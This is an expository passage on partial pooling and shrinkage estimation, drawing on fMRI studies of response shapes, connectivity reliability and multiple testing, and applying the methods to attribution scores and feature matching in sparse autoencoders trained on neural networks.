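Degras and Lindquist tested their model on the same 25 simulated response shapes, again with 15 subjects. Each simulated subject received ten stimuli, 30 seconds apart. They compared the model with the usual two-pass analysis, which used the standard curve. In 100 repetitions, the standard analysis reliably detected responses only in squares where its assumed shape was roughly right. The hierarchical model detected them consistently across all the shapes, with few false alarms elsewhere. It also estimated the peak time very accurately, though its width estimates were less accurate when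 the onset shifted. The hierarchical model also did better in each of four further simulations, which added correlated noise, individual curves, a second condition or faster stimuli.

In the pain study, the standard analysis of the twenty volunteers similarly found no activation for the hottest stimulus in two regions that process pain, the secondary somatosensory cortex and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, but the hierarchical model showed clear activation in the somatosensory region. The population curves in both regions differed from the standard shape (p < 0.01). The cingulate response was wider than the standard curve and the somatosensory response started later, although both peaked at about the same time. Some of the extra width could come from averaging people with different timing, as in the bell-curve example.

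These comparisons change two things at once, because the standard analysis fixes the shape of the curve and also does not pool curves across subjects. Earlier work by Lindquist and colleagues helps separate the two effects. Two of their seven models, smoothed FIR and inverse logit, fitted flexible curves to each person separately. The inverse logit model built each curve from three S-shaped pieces. Both models detected responses about equally well across all 25 shapes, and did only slightly worse than the standard curve where that curve was correct. Flexible shape alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement in these simulations.

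On the pain data, the inverse logit model also found activation in the somatosensory region without pooling curves, so pooling wasn't necessary for the finding. The smoothed FIR model, which is also flexible, didn't find it. Degras and Lindquist report that their model outperformed all seven earlier ones and that the somatosensory activation it found was much more robust, but they show only the comparison with the standard curve.

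Even a full comparison with the inverse logit model would not isolate the effect of pooling, because the hierarchical model also has a more detailed noise model, a penalty that favours plausible shapes, and a shared shape across temperatures. A cleaner test would keep all three features and compare splines fitted to each person separately with the same model after adding the population level.

The simulations provide even less evidence about individual curves. In the simulation that Degras and Lindquist repeated 100 times, all 15 subjects had the same underlying response shape within each square. Only one of the five simulations used a different curve for each subject, and its reported results are also about the group. The model may well improve individual estimates, but these experiments don't measure whether it does.

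The model also has trouble with voxels that don't respond. If every amplitude is zero, the population curve is flat whatever the values of $\gamma_k$, so its shape is undefined. The algorithm will still return a shape that fits the noise, and this can make a spurious amplitude look larger. The test for activation makes the problem worse by ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated shape. Degras and Lindquist suggest first using the rough curves from step 1 to check whether the voxel responds at all. A feature absent from every run would need a similar check before anyone compared its curves.

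The model fits each voxel's curve separately. Neighbouring voxels share noise settings, but a clear response in one doesn't help to estimate the shape in its neighbours. Degras and Lindquist call this independence implausible and suggest pooling across space as an extension.

### Predicting a second scan

Studies of resting-state connectivity test directly whether shrinkage improves estimates for individuals. Volunteers lie in the scanner without a task, and researchers calculate how strongly the signals from each pair of brain regions correlate. Each pair gives one number per person, so the two-level normal model applies. If researchers scan everyone twice, they can check estimates from the first scan against the second.

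In *Shrinkage prediction of seed-voxel brain connectivity using resting state fMRI*, Shou, Eloyan and colleagues (2014) predicted each person's second connectivity map from their first. Shrinking the first map towards the group's map greatly improved the predictions. Even the group's map alone, calculated from the other subjects, predicted a person's second map better than that person's own first map did.

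The two-level model explains how this can happen. Suppose the two scans have independent noise with variance $s^2$, people's true values have variance $t^2$, and the researcher knows the population mean. The expected squared errors in predicting the second scan are then:

- $2s^2$ from the person's own first scan, because both scans are noisy
- $s^2+t^2$ from the population mean
- $s^2+w s^2$ from the shrunken estimate, where $w$ is the shrinkage weight

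The mean is more accurate than the person's own scan whenever the differences between people are smaller than the noise. Even knowing the true value would leave an error of $s^2$, so no method can cut the error by more than half.

Nazari, Alavimajd and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of Brain Connectivity Map in Resting-State fMRI Data Using Shrinkage Estimator*, repeated the experiment with 21 healthy children aged 7 to 12, using very short scans of 74 images each. They also give figures for Shou and colleagues' study, which had 20 subjects and 210 images per scan. The table shows both sets of results as a percentage of the error from using the person's own first scan. The last row applies the formulas above to the six training runs from the earlier example, taking $s^2=0.0225$ and $t^2=0.0175$ as exact.

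| Data | Own first measurement | Group mean | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shou and colleagues, 20 people | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| Nazari and colleagues, 21 children | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| Six training runs (calculated) | 100 | 89 | 72 |

If all voxels are alike, the error of 75 for Shou and colleagues' group mean implies that $t^2$ is about half of $s^2$. The ideal weight on a person's own scan is then one third, and the formula predicts an error of 67 for the shrunken estimate, close to the actual 70. Shrinkage improved the predictions for 18 of the 20 people.

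In the children's data, shrinkage cut the error by 49% and helped every child, but the group mean alone cut it by 48%. By the same calculation, a child's own scan should get a weight of only about 3%. The shrunken maps are accurate mainly because they are nearly identical, so they contain very little information about how the children differ. The small advantage over the group mean is also uncertain, because Nazari and colleagues print a formula that wrongly gives a person's own data less weight when the data are more reliable.

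### Accuracy without individuality

In *Improving Reliability of Subject-Level Resting-State fMRI Parcellation with Shrinkage Estimators*, Mejia, Nebel and colleagues (2014) asked whether shrinkage also improves analyses that build on the correlations. They used two seven-minute scans of each of 20 adults from a public dataset and divided each person's motor cortex into five parcels of voxels with similar activity. Depending on how they estimated the noise, shrinkage cut the median squared error of the correlations by about 20% to 30%. For parcels based on one full scan, it raised the overlap with the parcels from the other scan from 0.40 to as much as 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match.

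A simulation in the same study shows that such averages can hide a loss of accuracy where subjects differ. Mejia and colleagues created a grid of 100 voxels in four parcels. The top and bottom of the grid were the same for every subject, but the boundary in the middle varied. When they estimated the noise from two scans, they gave the group mean a weight of about 74%, and the parcels became more accurate in both areas. Most of the methods that used a single scan overestimated the noise and raised that weight to between 85% and 90%. The higher weight made the parcels even more accurate where all subjects were the same, but in the middle rows it made them less accurate than they were with no shrinkage.

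The largest of these studies used 461 people from the Human Connectome Project, each scanned for about half an hour on each of two days. *Effects of Scan Length and Shrinkage on Reliability of Resting-State Functional Connectivity* (Mejia, Nebel and colleagues, 2016) estimated connectivity from the first 3.6 to 28.8 minutes of the first day's data and compared it with the raw estimate from all of the second day's data. Shrinkage reduced the error for most regions by 30% to 40% with the shortest scans and by 10% to 20% with the longest. Shrunken estimates from 3.6 minutes of data were about as accurate as raw estimates from 28.8 minutes.

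One result suggests caution about these gains. With 300 regions and the longest scans, one method of setting the weights accidentally replaced people's own data almost entirely with the group mean, because the scanner settings changed halfway through each visit. Another method, which used both days' scans, gave people's own data and the group mean roughly equal weight. The two methods had nearly identical errors, but if equal weights are right, the formulas above imply that the group mean alone should have a squared error a third higher than the equal mixture.

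The error measure probably explains the discrepancy. The study reports the median absolute error as a percentage of the second day's value. This measure favours low guesses, since guessing zero for every connection in every person would give an error of 100%. With 300 regions, the raw estimates from nearly half an hour of scanning had an error of about 90%. Because a useful estimate scores only slightly better than a guess of zero, the measure is a poor test of whether shrinkage preserves individual differences.

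Repeatability alone would be an even worse test, because complete pooling gives everyone the same estimate, which repeats almost perfectly. The usual alternative is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from stable differences between people. But shrinking everyone's estimate by the same factor reduces both parts of the variance equally, so the share doesn't change. *Improved estimation of subject-level functional connectivity using full and partial correlation* (Mejia, Nebel and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a version based on mean squared error, which is suitable for biased estimates. By this measure, in the same 461 people and 100 brain regions, shrinkage made estimates substantially more reliable at every scan length tested, even for the most reliable connections.

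Researchers could run the same kind of test on training runs. They would score a feature in every run on one set of prompts, shrink the scores, and use them to predict scores on a fresh set. The shrunken scores should predict better than both the raw scores and the plain average over runs. If they predict only as well as the average, researchers have learned what the runs have in common but nothing useful about how they differ. If the variances in the six-run example are right, the shrunken scores should have 28% less error than the raw scores and 19% less than the average.

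Pooling may help less for networks than for people, because a person's brain changes between scans. Mejia and colleagues (2014) found that the variation within a person was about five times what the limited number of images alone would produce, and they attribute the excess to real changes between sessions. A network with fixed weights does not change in this way, so a researcher can reduce most of its noise by using more prompts. The best estimate for each run will then put more weight on that run's own data.

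The second set of prompts has to be separate from the first. Mejia and colleagues also tried a common shortcut, comparing the first part of a scan with the whole scan. Even when that part was only 3.6 of the 28.8 minutes, the shortcut underestimated the error between days by 25% to 30%.

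## Pooling across brain regions and across features

So far, pooling has meant combining one measurement across many individuals, such as one voxel's response in twenty volunteers or one feature's score in six runs. A model can also pool many different measurements, such as the responses of 21 brain regions or the scores of thousands of features in one network. The regions or features are then the population. This kind of pooling can improve the estimates for a single run, but estimating how much runs differ requires more than one run, however many features are measured.

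Its main attraction is that it offers another way to deal with testing many things at once.

### The multiple-testing problem

If a researcher tests 1,000 features at the usual 5% level and none of them affects the output, about 50 will still look significant by chance. False positives like these made the dead salmon appear to have brain activity. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.00005. In fMRI, where there may be 100,000 voxels, researchers more often look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that are too large to be due to chance. This makes small regions hard to detect because they can't form large clusters.

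Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, contrast corrections for multiple comparisons with partial pooling. A correction typically only widens the interval around each estimate, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates themselves.

In *Handling Multiplicity in Neuroimaging through Bayesian Lenses with Hierarchical Modeling*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues argue that false positives are the wrong errors to worry about in brain imaging, because few regions have an effect of exactly zero. They focus instead on type S errors, where the estimate has the wrong sign, and type M errors, where its magnitude is wrong, usually exaggerated.

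Both errors are common among significant results from noisy data. Suppose a feature's true score is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.02. The estimate must be at least 0.039 in size to be significant, which happens only about 8% of the time. Significant estimates are almost five times too large on average, and 9% have the wrong sign. When the true effect is even smaller relative to the noise, the share with the wrong sign can approach 50%.

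In this example, a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests would cut the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign to about 1%. But hardly any estimates would pass, and those that did would be at least eight times too large. Chen's teaching slides call multiple-testing corrections useless against errors of both sign and magnitude, which is right only about magnitude.

### One model for 21 regions

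Chen and co-authors demonstrated their approach on brain scans of 124 children at rest. For each child, they calculated how strongly the signal in each of 21 regions correlated with the signal in the right temporo-parietal junction. They asked whether these correlations varied with the children's theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think.

Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Does the cluster thresholding strategy waste too much information?*, write the model for all the regions together. In slightly different notation, the correlation for region $r$ in child $j$ is

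$$y_{rj}=a+b\,x_j+\alpha_r+\beta_r x_j+\delta_j+\varepsilon_{rj},$$

where $x_j$ is the child's theory-of-mind score. The intercept $a$ and slope $b$ are averages over regions, $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$ are the region's deviations from them, $\delta_j$ is the child's own deviation and $\varepsilon_{rj}$ is noise. The model treats all of the deviations as draws from normal distributions:

$$(\alpha_r,\beta_r)\sim N(0,\Lambda),\qquad \delta_j\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad \varepsilon_{rj}\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

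The effect of interest in region $r$ is the slope $b+\beta_r$. The model assumes that the 21 regions' slopes come from one normal distribution, and it estimates the mean and width of that distribution from the data. This pulls noisy slope estimates towards the average slope, which 21 separate regressions would not do. The result for each region is a probability distribution for its effect, which gives the probability that the effect is positive.

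*Group Analysis* (Chen, 2019) reports that a conventional voxel-by-voxel analysis of these scans found two to four significant clusters, depending on the threshold. The joint model found strong evidence for eight or nine of the 21 regions (Chen's slides give both numbers). It also gave an estimate and an interval for each of the other regions, which a map of significant clusters leaves out.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because one analysis searched the whole brain and the other only 21 regions chosen in advance for their likely relevance. Chen, Xiao and colleagues also report in *Can Sensitivity and Specificity Be Gained Simultaneously in Neuroimaging?* that 21 separate regressions without any correction led to similar conclusions. Most of the extra findings therefore seem to come from searching fewer places and dropping the correction. Shrinkage gives a reason for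 dropping it only if the bell curve is a reasonable model of the regions.

The methods differ more clearly in a second example, in which Chen analysed correlations between all 120 pairs of 16 regions in 41 people doing a response-conflict task. Separate tests gave 63 pairs with p-values below 0.05, where about six would be expected by chance. None remained significant after a permutation-based correction, whereas the joint model gave strong evidence for 33.

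In this matrix-based model, the effect for a pair of regions is the sum of an overall average, a contribution from each region and a term for that pair. Researchers can use the region contributions to find regions with unusually strong connections in general, and Chen found strong evidence for four. A similar model could suit the connections in a neural network's circuit, but it would need separate sender and receiver terms because information flows in only one direction along each connection.

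Other researchers have adopted partial pooling across regions. *Acute brain responses to hypoglycaemia and hyperglycaemia in adolescents*, for example, uses it instead of a multiple-testing correction. But *Seeing more than the Tip of the Iceberg*, a review of alternatives to thresholding, describes the use of such methods as still limited.

### Do regions follow a bell curve?

The main objection is that researchers chose the 21 regions rather than drawing them at random from a population, and some resemble each other for known reasons. In *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III*, Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that neighbouring regions, or matching regions in the two hemispheres, may not be exchangeable with the rest. Ignoring such groups can make the results look more certain than they are. The estimate for one region also depends on which other regions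 are in the model, though Chen and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

Chen replies that separate regressions make a less plausible assumption. They give the same estimates as a Bayesian model with a flat prior, in which an effect of a million is as likely as an effect of 0.1. Chen calls the bell curve a "loose assumption" by comparison, because the model estimates its centre and width from the data. Researchers already assume a bell curve for differences between people.

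This is a good argument for some shrinkage. The James–Stein theorem also supports it, and doesn't require the effects to follow a bell curve. But the reply compares a bell curve only with no constraint at all, so it gives no reason to prefer a bell curve to a distribution with a few very large effects. The James–Stein guarantee also doesn't apply to the individual regions that have those effects.

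The model checks have the same limitation. In a posterior predictive check, the researcher simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Chen and colleagues found that data simulated from the joint model resembled the real data more closely than data simulated from the separate regressions. They also used leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each data point from all the others. Pooling fitted individual regions less closely but gave a better fit overall.

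Both checks favour pooling over no pooling, but they are weak tests of the bell curve assumption because little can be learned about the shape of a distribution from 21 regional effects. A better test would fit the same model with several different priors and compare their predictions for regions left out entirely.

*Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations* covers more regions, 268 in all, and the bell curve fits them poorly. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the brain signals of 68 children matched while the children watched a short animated film. The model estimated an average correlation of 0.057 between children, with a standard deviation of 0.106 between regions. In any region, the average correlation over all pairs of 68 signals can't be lower than −1/67, or about −0.015, because the variance of their sum can't be negative. A bell curve with the estimated values puts about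 a quarter of the regions below that limit, so the real distribution must be lopsided. The strongest correlations are in the visual and auditory areas.

Chen and colleagues used cross-validation to compare the joint model with and without a term for each pair of children. Both versions had the same bell curve for the regions, so the comparison did not address this problem.

### Thousands of features in one network

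In a single network, features take the place of brain regions. Each feature is measured repeatedly across prompts, as each region was measured across children in the fMRI study. The bell curve fits even worse here because most attribution scores are close to zero.

An effect of exactly zero may be implausible for a brain region, but it is common for an SAE feature. Most features are inactive on any one prompt. In the task where the model has to name a later year, a feature for French text is inactive on every English prompt. Overwriting its activation with the value from the corrupted prompt replaces zero with zero, so its score is exactly zero. A punctuation feature that is equally active on both prompts also scores zero. Many of the remaining features have little influence on the output, and a few, such as those that represent the year, may account for most of the effect.

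A small hypothetical example shows what a Gaussian prior does to such scores. It has 1,000 features, not counting those that are never active. The true average score is zero for 980 of them, and the other 20 have true scores from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.20. Each measured score has a standard error of 0.02.

The variance of all 1,000 true scores is $0.02\times0.20^2=0.0008$ and the noise variance is 0.0004, so a Gaussian prior gives every feature a shrinkage weight of 2/3. That is too high for the 980 features with no effect and too low for the other 20. A measured score of 0.30 becomes 0.20, a change of five standard errors. Pooling still reduces the expected total squared error by a third, but it makes the expected squared error for the 20 features with an effect almost 12 times as large.

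Sparse and heavy-tailed priors shrink small scores strongly and leave large ones almost unchanged. The spike-and-slab prior assumes that each true score is exactly zero with probability $1-p$ (the spike) and otherwise comes from a wide normal distribution with variance $v^2$ (the slab). Its estimate for a feature with measured score $y_r$ is

$$\tilde\theta_r=P(\theta_r\neq0\mid y_r)\,\frac{v^2}{v^2+s^2}\,y_r.$$

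The last two factors are the usual shrinkage formula, and the first is the probability that the feature has any effect. *Jointly estimating individual and group networks from fMRI data* similarly gives a probability that each connection in a brain network is present, for individuals and for the group.

The horseshoe prior has no exact zeros. It gives each feature its own scale:

$$\theta_r\sim N(0,\lambda_r^2\tau^2),\qquad \lambda_r\sim\text{half-Cauchy}(0,1).$$

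All features share the scale $\tau$, and a small $\tau$ pulls most scores close to zero. The half-Cauchy has a long tail, so a few features can have a large $\lambda_r$, which leaves their scores mostly unshrunk.

The table gives the estimates for four measured scores. The spike-and-slab prior uses the true values of $p$ and $v$, and the horseshoe uses $\tau=0.0004$, which is 2% of the standard error.

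| Measured score | Gaussian | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 0.06 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.08 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The prior also determines whether pooling solves the multiple-testing problem. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, a feature's 95% interval excludes zero if its measured score is more than $1.96/\sqrt{w}$ standard errors from zero. In this example the threshold is 2.4 standard errors, which is only slightly stricter than an ordinary test. The next table gives the expected number of features each method reports.

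| Method | Real effects found, out of 20 | False findings, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, no correction | 17 | 49 |
| Separate tests, Bonferroni | 14 | Fewer than 1 |
| Gaussian prior, 95% interval excludes zero | 16 | 16 |
| Spike-and-slab, probability of an effect above 95% | 13 | Fewer than 1 |

Half of the features reported with the Gaussian prior have no effect, although the model assigns each one at least a 97.5% probability of having the reported sign. Partial pooling can therefore safely replace a correction only if the prior has roughly the right shape.

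The spike-and-slab prior finds no more real effects than the Bonferroni correction, but it gives better estimates and a probability that each borderline feature is a real effect. For example, a score of 0.08 just misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.081, but the spike-and-slab model gives it an 85% chance of being real.

A researcher wouldn't know $p$ and $v$ in advance, but can often estimate them reasonably well, because thousands of features provide much more information about the shape of their population than six runs do about theirs. The estimates are less reliable if the errors are correlated, which is likely when all the scores come from the same prompts. The spike-and-slab prior also fits poorly when every component has some small effect, as might be true of attention heads, and the horseshoe prior would be better in that case.

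A Student's t-distribution is a simpler heavy-tailed choice, but it has to describe the differences between regions if it is to protect a region with an unusually large effect from being pulled too far towards the others. *Evidence of functional connectivity disruptions between auditory and non-auditory regions in adolescents* mentions this use as an alternative to the Gaussian. *Layer-specific, retinotopically-diffuse modulation in human visual cortex* instead uses a t-distribution for the measurements and keeps a Gaussian for the effects of its 15 regions. That reduces the influence of outlying measurements, but the model still pulls an exceptional region towards the others.

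### Grouping features before pooling

Even a heavy-tailed prior treats all the features as exchangeable, but a researcher may know that some groups of features tend to have larger effects than others. For example, features in later layers might have larger effects on the output in a particular task. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the early layers and 0.05 in the late layers, with a normal distribution in each group and a standard error of 0.02. The correct shrinkage weights are 0.20 and 0.86. If the groups are the same size and the researcher pools them, every feature gets a weight of 0.76. A measured score of 0.06 then becomes 0.046, when it should become 0.012 in an early layer and 0.052 in a late one.

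Grouping can also change which findings are significant. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) describes a brain-imaging study with far more strong signals in the front half of the brain than in the back. The analysis limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, to 10%. Analyzed separately, the front had 281 significant voxels and the back had none. In a combined analysis, nine voxels in the back also became significant, because the many real effects in the front made moderately strong signals in the back look more credible than they were.

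Features within smaller groups are more alike, but each group's variance is estimated less precisely. A variance is hard to estimate from six features, just as it is from six runs. One compromise is to add another level to the model, in which the groups' variances also come from a shared distribution, so that the estimates for small groups use information from the other groups.

Another option is to let the prior depend on known properties instead of dividing the data into groups. *False discovery rate regression* (2013) uses the physical and functional relationships between pairs of neurons to adjust the probability that each pair has a real effect. It warns that splitting the data into subsets requires case-by-case judgments and creates a new multiple-testing problem, because a researcher can try many different splits. For SAE features, the prior could depend on the layer and on how often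 the feature is active in ordinary text. The researcher can record both before calculating any attribution scores, so the scores can't influence the choice.

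## Matching features between runs before pooling them

To pool a feature's scores across runs, a researcher has to identify that feature in each run. In fMRI, registration matches locations across brains, but an SAE's features have no fixed order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's features, together with their weights, leaves its output unchanged. Feature 17 in one run therefore may not correspond to feature 17 in another.

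Suppose two runs each learn a feature for French, with direction (1, 0), and a feature for cooking, with direction (0, 1). French is feature 1 in run A and feature 2 in run B, and cooking is the reverse. Averaging the directions by feature number gives (0.5, 0.5) for both numbers, which is halfway between French and cooking and matches no feature in either run. If French has an attribution score of 0.60 and cooking a score of 0.10 in both runs, the average score for each number is 0.35. The scores for each number also appear to vary between runs, with a sample variance of 0.125, although the runs differ only in how their features are numbered.

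Features sometimes keep the same number from one run to the next. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that when an SAE was trained twice with different seeds, more than 99.5% of features kept their number, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. This is probably because both runs started from the same earlier SAE. Without a shared starting point, a researcher has to match the features.

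A researcher can directly compare feature directions from several SAEs trained on one network, because the SAEs describe the same activation space. SAEs trained on different networks describe different spaces, so the researcher has to relate these spaces before comparing directions.

### Several SAEs on one network

Training several SAEs on one network is like analysing one person's brain scan several times with software that starts from a random guess. Any differences between the SAEs come from the method, because the network stays the same. Pooling across these SAEs can show which features the method finds reliably, but not whether a network from another training run would have them.

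The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other SAE. Two features can then end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment prevents this by choosing the pairing $\pi$ that maximises the total similarity,

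$$\sum_i \cos\left(d_i^A,\,d_{\pi(i)}^B\right),$$

where $d_i^A$ is the direction of feature $i$ in SAE A. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

Suppose SAE A's first feature has cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 with SAE B's first and second features, and A's second feature has similarities of 0.98 and 0.29. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of A's features with B's first. One-to-one assignment pairs A's second feature with B's first and leaves A's first with its second-best match, because this gives a total similarity of 1.78, compared with 1.19 for the other one-to-one pairing.

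Both rules always return a partner, even for a feature with no real counterpart, so researchers also set a minimum cosine similarity, often 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so the averaged direction in the example would match both French and cooking. That threshold is still far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

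### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one-to-one between SAEs twice, first by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions (what each feature adds to the reconstruction) and then by that of their encoder directions (which determine when each feature is active). They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared about 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

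Small dictionaries are much more repeatable, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also found. The studies in the table use different networks and slightly different matching criteria, so only the broad trend is comparable.

| Source | Features per SAE | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
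| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

More training data also increases the share of features that match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With these amounts of data, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction isn't evidence that the features are repeatable.

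Comparing two SAEs shows how many features match, but reveals little about how reliably a given feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They used the nearest-neighbour rule, but one-to-one assignment gave almost the same matches.

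The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features had rates near the middle of the range. Between 45% and 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8% to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times more training data, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

These rates look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders and used smaller dictionaries. In their experiments, quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the share of unstable features from 8% to 5% in the same GPT-2 layer, but raised it from 6% to 47% in a layer of Pythia 160M. Researchers therefore have to measure how often features reappear for each network and SAE design.

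### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how important the features were by setting some of them to zero and measuring how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations. They also fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token predictions. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

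Unstable features often detect spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often detect phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and related negations. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from short descriptions alone. An inventory of stable features would therefore keep most of what matters for GPT-2's average predictions, but leave out much of its handling of spelling. The test also provides little information about prompts on which a rare feature is active, because it averages over ordinary text.

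Checking whether features reappear across seeds helps detect one kind of false finding, features that seem meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many of the features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but few reappeared across seeds. Finding such features in a random network resembles the dead-salmon result, in which an fMRI analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead fish.

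They also used the 96 SAEs to build new ones. They pooled all the features, removed near-duplicates, started a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates, and trained it briefly on about two million tokens. This SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. On four standard tests, it did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the other two. An SAE built from the features with the lowest rates did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

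During the brief training, some features in the new SAE drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates. Those directions therefore seem to help with reconstruction, even though different SAEs learn different ones.

### Shrinking reappearance rates

Few researchers will train 96 SAEs. With only five others for comparison, the raw reappearance rate can take just six values, and a rate of 0 or 1 is too extreme to take literally. Partial pooling can help here too, using a model for counts. If feature $i$ reappears in $x_i$ of $n$ other SAEs, let

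$$x_i\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p_i),\qquad p_i\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The beta distribution describes how the true rates $p_i$ vary between features, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The estimate for one feature is

$$\tilde p_i=\frac{\alpha+x_i}{\alpha+\beta+n}=w\,\frac{x_i}{n}+(1-w)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}.$$

As before, $w$ is the shrinkage weight.

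We assume a Beta(0.6, 0.2) prior, which has a mean of 0.75 and is U-shaped, with most of its probability near 0 and 1. With five other SAEs, the shrinkage weight is 0.86. The table compares the estimates with those from a Beta(6, 2) prior, which has the same mean but a single peak.

| Found in | Raw rate | Beta(0.6, 0.2) | Beta(6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 other SAEs | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 3 of 5 other SAEs | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
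| 0 of 5 other SAEs | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The hump-shaped prior gives a feature that never reappeared a rate of nearly one half, because it attributes the absence to chance. The U-shaped prior fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results much better. It puts 47% of features at rates of 0.95 or more, about the share they found, but only 5% at rates of 0.05 or less, where they found 8% to 10%. The estimate of 0.10 is therefore probably a little high.

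With five SAEs, stable features are easier to identify than unstable ones. Under the U-shaped prior, a feature found in all five has an 80% chance of being stable, but a feature found in none has only a 45% chance of being unstable. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that pools from four SAEs were enough to select mostly features with high rates.

The prior describes features taken from one SAE. A list pooled from many SAEs would need a prior with far more probability near zero, because it has a much larger share of rare features. A stable feature enters the list once, but each SAE adds its own one-off features. If 8% of the features in each of 96 SAEs appeared nowhere else, the list would have about 126,000 one-off features and about 7,300 stable ones.

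### Similar directions with different effects

Two features with matching directions may still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. An attribution score depends on both direction and activity, so matching features by direction alone may pair two quite different quantities.

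*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often matched features have similar effects on a network's output. Li trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution from the network, separately removed the contribution of its one-to-one match in another SAE, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

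A simple formula shows why direction is not enough. At the layer where the SAE operates, the squared difference between two features' contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the features' directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their patterns of activity agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c$ is 0.7, the difference is at least 51%, even with identical activity patterns and the best possible ratio. If $c$ is 0.95, $\rho$ is 0.80 and the strengths are equal, the difference is 48%.

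Li found that a cut-off of 25% on this formula correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it also worked well on new images and a second sample of features. Researchers can therefore screen matches before pooling without running the rest of the network for every pair.

Even a good pairing rule fails when one SAE uses two features for what another represents with one. Suppose SAE A has a feature for days of the week with a score of 0.40, while SAE B has separate features for weekdays and weekends with scores of 0.25 and 0.15. If no prompt activates both of B's features, their scores add up to 0.40. But one-to-one matching would compare A's 0.40 with only the weekday feature's 0.25, creating a false difference between the SAEs.

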